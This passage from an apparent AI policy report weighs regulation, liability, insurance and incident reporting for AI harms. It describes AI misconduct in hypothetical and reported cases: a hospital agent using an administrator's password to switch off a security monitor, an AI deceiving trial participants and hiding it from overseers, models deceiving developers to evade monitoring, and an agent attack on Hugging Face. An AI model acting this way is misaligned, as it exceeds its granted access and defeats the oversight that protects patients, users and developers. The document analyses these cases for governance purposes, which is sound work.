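A more informative trial changes this. If use at one-tenth scale exposed a harmful system nine times in ten, the trial would be worth about 6.4, even with no way to withdraw the part already in use. That fits the advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an opinion article that calls for small-scale experiments rather than a pause in development. The advice is good for harms that appear in a small sample, such as students learning less, but it helps less with dangers that depend on scale or on one malicious user in a million.

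The worked example favours early permission more than Gans's model does, because it assumes that nobody is hurt until we know whether the technology is harmful. In his model, a harmful technology does damage from the first period. With the example's numbers, no discounting and perfectly reliable withdrawal, full permission is then worth 10 in use, minus 20 in average first-period damage, plus 9 later, for a total of −1. Holding back is slightly better, at 0. Learning by doing is therefore much more attractive when the first sign of trouble is a near miss than when it is actual harm.

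Gans considers ways governments could make learning more useful, such as improving laboratory tests or funding alternative AI designs that people could switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. Governments could also invest in limiting the damage, for example through better cybersecurity. But when adoption is reversible, this weakens the argument for adopting AI rapidly in order to learn about it, because the knowledge would prevent less harm.

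### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In both of these models, the regulator has the same information as everyone else. In practice, a developer usually learns about its system first and has reasons to withhold bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. They look for the rule that does best when the developer's learning takes the course that is worst for society.

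The resulting rule has a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as development proceeds, and a hard cap. Below the cap, the developer can respond to what it finds. If the findings are bad enough for the developer to stop, society would want it to stop too, because the developer wants to continue more than society does.

The cap deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose that in the worked example the developer keeps the whole benefit of 10 but would pay only 50 of the 200 in damage. It gains from second-period use if it puts the chance of harm below 20%, but society gains only if the chance is below 5%. If months pass without an accident and the developer's estimate drops from 18% to 8%, the developer is sincerely more confident, but society would still want it to stop. They show that without a cap, the expected loss to society can grow without limit as development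 goes further. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose failures are rare and extreme, because people become confident when they see no disasters.

When the regulator also learns, the best rule is to raise the cap as the regulator grows more confident that the technology is safe, and to lower it as the regulator grows more worried. This is a form of adaptive regulation, but it starts with a limit. Only the regulator's own beliefs should move the cap, so a developer's assurances should not affect it until the regulator has evidence for them.

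Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to regulatory sandboxes. More than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. The resemblance is only partial, because an ordinary sandbox gives firms that apply a temporary exemption from some rules, whereas the cap in the model binds every developer.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by the same two economists, combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. The regulator limits how far a developer can scale up the technology in each period, and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. A developer may go more slowly to keep its own options open. This speed limit again gives the best guaranteed result. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later with a better one.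 That matters because a developer who expects the regulator to give way can plan around it. The result still holds when the model includes the possibility that a slower pace gives people time to make a dangerous technology safer.

The regulator can rely on these results without knowing how the developer learns, but not if its starting estimate of the danger is bad. It also has to measure how far each developer has scaled up and be able to stop further scaling. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

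They do say that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. In any case, a good outcome is weak evidence that a gamble was wise. In the worked example, the system is safe nine times in ten, even in the case where withdrawal never works and permitting the system is the wrong choice.

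### Rivals, mistaken signals and very large losses

None of these models includes a second country. Suppose a rival state will use the same system whatever the regulator does, withdrawal never works, and the harm would cross borders in full. Holding back at home then yields 9 but leaves the average damage of 20, for a total of −11, while permitting the system is still worth 0. An agreement that bound both countries would restore the value of holding back to 9. A government in this position therefore has as much reason to seek an agreement as to permit the system, provided it could check that the other side was complying.

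The signals in these models are also cleaner than real ones. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, disasters are unmistakable, and Gans allows for unnoticed harm but not for false alarms. Evaluation awareness makes missed harm a serious possibility for AI. If, in the example, the evidence misses a harmful system one time in five, the value of holding back falls from 9 to 5.2, and the value of permission falls from 19q to 15.2q. The level of q above which permission is the better choice then drops from about 0.47 to 0.34. Poor tests weaken the case for waiting because the regulator gains little by waiting for bad information. They also reduce the value of permission, so better tests would help the regulator either way.

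The size of the loss matters most. If a harmful system would cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, and time reveals the truth, permission is better only when withdrawal works more than 95% of the time. If only use reveals the truth, permission is better for any positive q at a loss of 200, but at 2,000 q has to exceed about 0.9. Below that level, the regulator should not permit the system and should not expect to learn anything by waiting.

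Human extinction is hard to fit into this arithmetic because Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output and treat each unit lost as equally bad. They point to a model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI raises growth but carries a small chance of extinction. In that model, whether to use AI depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. Even when the loss is finite, withdrawal may have to be more reliable than any regulator could show. For a loss of 20,000, it would have to work about 995 times in 1,000, and no one has withdrawn enough dangerous AI systems to know whether it would.

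## Can liability after harm make AI developers careful enough?

Liability also addresses Acemoglu and Lensman's worry about firms that do not bear the full damage from a new technology, because it makes whoever causes the damage pay for it. It appeals to people who would rather wait for evidence, because developers can release a model without permission and no official has to estimate the danger beforehand. But courts award damages after harm occurs, so liability can prevent harm only if developers expect to pay and take care to avoid it.

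### How expected damages lead to care

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and $100 million of testing and safeguards would halve that chance. These measures would cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, saving society five times what they cost. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would save the same $500 million, so it would buy them.

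In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the legal economist Steven Shavell describes the general case of a firm that spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing an accident with harm h. Society wants to minimize x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected harm. A firm that pays h after every accident wants to minimize the same sum.

Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, the usual rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. In Shavell's simplest model both rules produce the right amount of care, but only strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm that care doesn't prevent. A developer that buys the safeguards still exposes other people to $500 million of expected harm. Under negligence it owes nothing for that harm, so it may release more such systems than it would if it had to pay.

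In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published in 1984, Shavell named four things that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

- Knowledge. If firms understand the risk better than officials do, liability lets them act on what they know, while a regulator may write the wrong rule.
- Ability to pay. A firm that cannot pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it.
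- The chance of a lawsuit. If a firm escapes suit four times in five, damages have to be five times the harm to keep its incentive intact.
- Administrative cost. Liability costs nothing to run until someone is hurt, but then it is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that victims receive a dollar for every dollar or more that the system spends on lawyers, courts and the parties' time.

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. The case for regulation is stronger where the harm could exceed what a developer can pay, or where it is spread so thinly that a lawsuit is unlikely. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of AI-generated misinformation in an election, which is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that governments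 generally do best to use both, because they fail in different ways.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose the developer in the example has only $10 billion in assets. That is the most it can lose, even if its system causes $100 billion of harm. Its expected loss is therefore $100 million without the safeguards and $50 million with them. The safeguards cost $100 million and save the developer only $50 million, so it skips them, even though they would reduce expected harm by $500 million. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. With the same figures, the developer would need at least $20 billion at stake for the safeguards to pay for themselves.

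Compulsory insurance can fill the gap. Suppose the law requires $30 billion of cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the payout it expects. The safeguards cut that premium from $300 million to $150 million, which is enough on its own to justify buying them. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has bought them. If it charges the same premium either way, the safeguards again save the developer only $50 million in expected losses to its own assets.

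| What the developer has at stake | Saving from the safeguards | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The full $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Its own $10 billion, strict liability | $50 million | No |
| Its own $10 billion, negligence | $100 million | Breaks even |
| $30 billion of cover, premium reflects care | $150 million on the premium | Yes |
| $30 billion of cover, premium ignores care | $50 million | No |

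When damage could exceed what a developer is worth, negligence gives it more reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a careful firm pays nothing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer goes bankrupt in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

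This advantage is limited. It depends on courts judging care accurately, and in the main example a developer with only $5 billion would skip the safeguards under either rule.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for frontier AI. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for treating frontier AI development similarly. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where experts disagree. Developers would also have a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence law requires only established ones.

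Ramakrishnan objects that developers capture only part of the benefits of their models. A model skilled at finding software flaws might help thousands of defenders as well as a few attackers. A developer that had to pay for every attack but earned little from the defence might withhold the model. Weil would reward the benefits separately, with grants or tax credits. This works if governments can tell which benefits to reward, but they have no better information about the benefits than about the risks.

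There is a good case for strict liability when a developer can afford to pay for the harm. When the harm is larger, strict liability can remove the developer's incentive to choose the lesser disaster. Neither rule helps much once a company is in trouble. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer facing ruinous damages might rush into something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

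The main proposal in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) addresses harms too large for anyone to pay for. Because courts can't collect damages after such a catastrophe, Weil wants them to collect earlier, when a system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and struggles to find volunteers. It deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each a further $20 million in punitive damages.

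Punitive damages this large would be hard to win under current American law. Courts normally reserve them for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award high multiples of the ordinary damages, and here the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change this, but would prefer legislatures to do it in advance, because developers change their behaviour when they expect to pay.

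The award also depends on the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have better information than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. That's true, but one failure is weak evidence of whether the chance of a much larger one was 0.2% or 0.002%, and the award would be a hundred times larger at the higher figure.

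A $2 billion charge reflects the whole risk only if every deployment like this one ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, Shavell's rule, which raises damages to make up for the times firms escape suit, would multiply the award by ten, to $20 billion, and many developers would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if catastrophes tend to occur without smaller harms first. It also fails if developers can cheaply prevent the small harms without reducing the large risk.

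### Insurers in place of regulators

Weil would also make developers carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover itself. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, but in practice it is close to strong precaution, with an insurer as the regulator.

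Insurance cover as large as in the example does not exist. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cover at roughly $300 million, and the limits of specialist AI policies for other businesses at $25 million to $50 million at most. With $300 million of cover, the safeguards in the example would lower the premium by $1.5 million. More than 60 ordinary insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies, and state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

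CSIS thinks this could change, because insurers have often made dangerous activities safer. Fire insurers founded the body that writes much of America's fire code, and car insurers paid for an institute, founded in 1959, whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design for decades. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

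Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, read the history of cyber insurance less favourably. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data and a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed technical detail, and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry. This matches the last row of the table, where insurance exists but does not make companies more careful. Some lawyers supplied by insurers after an attack discouraged investigators from recording which defences had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the record.

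Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to cope with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and public, but not with most risks from general-purpose models. CSIS agrees with much of this and wants the government to license independent organisations to check AI systems for insurers. These checks might let insurers base premiums on how careful developers are.

Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also leave potential victims worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Insurance cannot replace liability, however, because a company that owes nothing for harm has little to insure, according to comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

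Governments could also cover losses too large for insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of American nuclear plants buy insurance, limited their liability and left the public to bear losses above the limit. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI, because a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. This would help victims, but in the worked example any limit below $20 billion would leave the developer without a reason to buy the safeguards, even if the government fully compensated everyone. Weil opposes such an arrangement for that reason, and adds that nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas engineers can do this for a reactor.

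Some proposals would reduce liability in return for safety measures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers opt into certification by private bodies that the government oversees. Certified developers would be shielded from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The scheme would then rely on certification to make developers careful about misuse, because they would be protected from these lawsuits even if the certification standards were too weak.

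### What a plaintiff has to prove

A person who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. Each element raises difficulties with AI, but Ramakrishnan thinks American courts can overcome most of them.

The duty of care clearly covers physical injury, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent cheats a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer, because the software is not a person who can commit fraud. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their systems do not do anything that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it.

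A plaintiff usually needs internal documents and expert witnesses to prove that a developer was careless, and many of the experts have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan suggests that juries should be able to infer carelessness from some failures alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide.

Causation may be the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test and its model later gave dangerous advice. The plaintiff would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult, and sees this as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the proof of causation before, for instance for people with cancer from asbestos, when the normal rule would have defeated a whole class of deserving claims. Courts may not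 do the same for AI, however. Causation is even harder to prove when a model's weights are public, because a company that hosts its own model keeps logs that could link it to an attack, while a downloaded copy may leave none.

Plaintiffs can also sue under product liability, where they may win by showing that a product was defective, for instance because it was less safe than consumers would expect. They do not always have to prove carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot does. Product liability covers only things that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a model stolen from a developer, or one that escapes from internal use and breaks into another company's systems, as in the Hugging Face attack, but negligence could cover both.

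The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Courts will be able to presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and to order companies to disclose evidence. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date, so nobody yet knows how well they work. A companion AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier, including some for harms that product law doesn't cover, such as discrimination. The European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press.

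In the United States, the changes have come mainly from the states. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and lets people injured by companion chatbots sue the operators. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, puts much less financial pressure on developers. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

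### The chatbot lawsuits

The first large test of these rules involves chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle that case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or the company was careless.

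OpenAI faces more claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on a single day in November. In December the estate of a woman killed by her son alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and that Raine had an existing mental illness. The dispute is therefore about care and causation, the hardest parts of a negligence claim to prove against an AI developer.

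Both companies changed their products long before any court could have ordered them to pay. Character.AI announced new safety features in the week Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. The speed of these changes supports Weil's view that the expectation of damages matters more than the award.

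It is hard to know how much of this the lawsuits caused, because regulators and legislators were also putting pressure on companies at the time. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed its law on them the next month. The most important change, Character.AI's restriction on minors, also came much later than the first ones. It took effect about 21 months after the death that led to Garcia's suit, and teenagers kept using the product in the meantime.

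### Character.AI runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that its debts exceeded $50 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blamed high costs, as well as possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. The lawsuits probably contributed to the failure, but a product this expensive to develop might have failed without them.

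Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360 describes that as the baseline bid in a planned auction. The $20 million would cover less than half of the company's debts, even before the costs of the bankruptcy case. People with injury claims generally rank behind secured lenders. The families who settled in January settled with Google as well as Character.ai, but users whose injuries come to light later may have a claim only against what is left of the company.

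Bankruptcy gives public authorities some influence over what happens next. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and users' private data, and reserved the right to object.

Character.AI, which had more than 20 million monthly users, ran short of money while facing lawsuits over individual deaths and injuries. The judgment-proof problem can therefore arise with much smaller harms than the $100 billion example suggests. Large developers can pay far more. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which CSIS says it is paying from its own balance sheet. For companies of that size, damages could plausibly deter harms costing a few billion dollars, but not ones costing hundreds of billions.

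### Do lawsuits produce evidence or suppress it?

Lawsuits can uncover facts that no regulator has asked for. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch ahead of Google. Ramakrishnan also cites research finding that private litigants' investigations have helped start car recalls. Such facts are useful to anyone who wants regulation to follow evidence, although a settlement can end a case before the public learns much.

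The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason not to test for dangers. If a developer finds one, the results could become evidence for a future plaintiff, and the developer may face punitive damages for having known. Drug and car makers have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test or report. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI because society depends on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models.

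Legislatures could push the other way. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors after some catastrophes, but doubts that these would be enough. Ramakrishnan's views have changed since 2024, when *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, treated liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Later that year Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that such capabilities were emerging, and that independent parties needed legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone was hurt.

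## Can incident reports supply the evidence for later rules?

Lawsuits reveal facts about AI failures slowly and one case at a time. Governments use incident reporting to collect such facts early and routinely, so they can compare failures and write rules to address them. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, as do Casper and colleagues.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to reorganise its records. The agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to switch off a security monitor that was slowing its work. An engineer notices within the hour and turns the monitor back on, and no patient is harmed. This near miss matters because hundreds of other hospitals may be running the same agent.

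For the event to change a rule, the engineer has to report it to someone outside the hospital who collects reports of that kind. Somebody then has to find out why the agent did it and share the answer with other hospitals and developers. Finally, a body with legal power has to decide that the case, or a pattern of similar ones, justifies a new rule.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They describe seven choices that the designer of a system has to make:

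- Policy goal. The system can help people learn from failures or hold someone accountable for them.
- Reporters and recipients. Companies, employees, users or victims may report, and the recipient may be a regulator or another body.
- Type of incident. Reports may concern safety, rights or security.
- Level of risk. The system can collect hazards, situations that expose people to them, near misses, or only actual harm.
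- Enforcement. Reporting can be voluntary or compulsory.
- Anonymity. The reporter's identity may be open, confidential or unknown even to the recipient.
- Action afterwards. The recipient may share lessons with the industry, publish information, audit the company or take regulatory action.

In the hospital case, a system that takes reports only from AI developers would probably miss the event, because the developer may not know about it. A system that takes only reports of actual harm would probably miss it too. If the body receiving the reports could fine the hospital for storing its passwords carelessly, the engineer's managers might prefer not to report the event.

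This last problem is why Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability. People are more candid when they don't expect punishment, but a regulator can't hold anyone responsible without names and evidence. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need a separate system for each.

Incident reporting may also need several channels, because different people see different failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

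### How aviation separates learning from blame

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Under this arrangement, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA also waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

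A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It is independent of the FAA, whose own rules or air traffic controllers may have contributed to an accident. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

This system can turn evidence from an accident into a rule, but doing so can take more than a decade. In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank. By December the NTSB had recommended that the FAA make fuel tanks less flammable, but the FAA did not issue a rule requiring this until July 2008, partly because early designs looked too expensive. Airlines then had several more years to fit the equipment. Investigators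 had identified the danger within five months, so nearly all of the delay came afterwards.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, and an AI failure is often harder to recognise than a plane crash. Airliners carry recorders that preserve evidence of a crash, but an AI developer may not keep the records that would explain an agent's behaviour.

### What the AI laws require

American states have mostly followed California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier AI law, introduced the term "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. Illinois passed a law in July 2026, modelled largely on the other two, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*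 describe the Illinois law's reporting terms. The European Union's AI Act applies to a wider set of models, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
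| New York, RAISE Act, in force 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315, mostly in force 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

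In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of these events:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model's evasion of control.
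3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The hospital's near miss would fall outside all four, because nobody was hurt and the monitor the agent switched off belonged to the hospital, not the agent's developer. If a foreign government stole a developer's model weights, this definition would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to physical injury or a catastrophe. The EU's code of practice is stricter and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights.

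Both states considered wider definitions of a reportable incident. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that Californian lawmakers narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred. The RAISE Act as first signed covered the theft or escape of weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorised use of a model, according to the National Law Review. But Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the bill with a text nearly identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and the 2026 amendment adopted California's definition. A common definition makes compliance simpler for companies, but New York will not receive reports of the near misses that California's definition excludes.

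California and New York require developers to file a brief report giving the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials must review these reports, but neither law requires anyone to investigate the cause.

The public will not see the reports either. Both states exempt them from public-records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The EU does not require developers to publish theirs.

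Penalties differ far more. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's is the same for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but these fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the EU Act, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be about $300 million.

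### Triggers that wait for harm

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for reporting serious AI incidents, borrowing from fields such as public health and finance. They tested the criteria on ten incidents, varying some of them to see what would change the result. Five incidents qualified for international escalation, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, and two produced a lower-level alert. Using the criteria, the researchers discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had chosen as a near miss involving weapons.

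The team wrote the criteria and chose the incidents, so these scores are weak evidence of how a real system would perform. Their comparison with existing law is more informative. They found that all four of the EU Act's categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. In SB 53, only the item on deceptive models applies without confirmed harm. The paper quotes SB 53's definition for whistleblowers, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage. The definition for company reports is narrower, which strengthens the finding.

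Harm is easier to verify than danger, and a rule that required a report of every odd output would overwhelm officials, so there are reasons to wait for harm. But a developer may see its model give someone weapons advice and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization already has a rule of this kind, which requires countries to notify it of any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

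Harm can also go unreported when it is spread across many small events. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate as moderate harm, but together they were severe. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk refers to a "single incident" and does not provide for adding such cases together. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures that share a root cause.

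Some harms have no clear beginning, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Gomez and colleagues propose handling these the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and escalates when they exceed a set limit. An AI company could report an abnormal rise in signs of distress among its users. This would work only if companies measured distress the same way, which they do not yet do.

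Better definitions may take years to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### What the evidence amounts to so far

Most public evidence about AI incidents comes from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and publishes those that pass its editors' checks, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the web for media reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that independent databases rely mainly on press coverage and other public reports. CSET (2025) proposes a standard set of facts to include in future reports.

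These databases can show that a type of harm exists, for which a single well-documented case may be enough, but not how common it is. The number of stories depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm and how often the news covers the harm. Suppose a database lists 50 chatbot injuries one year and 100 the next. If use tripled and news coverage was equally thorough in both years, the rate of injury fell by a third. If use stayed level but journalists became twice as likely to cover an injury, the rate did not change. The count fits both explanations because it has no denominator, such as the number of users or conversations.

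AI companies know how many people use their products, so they can estimate what share of users show signs of a problem. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. This is much better evidence of how common the problem is than a list of news stories, but it does not show that the chatbot caused any of these emergencies. To test that, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

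Compulsory reporting has added almost nothing to the public record in the United States. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that state officials thought the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

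Few rules for general-purpose AI appear to rest on systematic incident data. Lawmakers have instead responded to individual cases. The congressional bill for an AI kill switch cited the Hugging Face attack, and California's law on companion chatbots followed lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Lawmakers learned of these cases from company disclosures, court filings and journalists. Car regulators have gone further by requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

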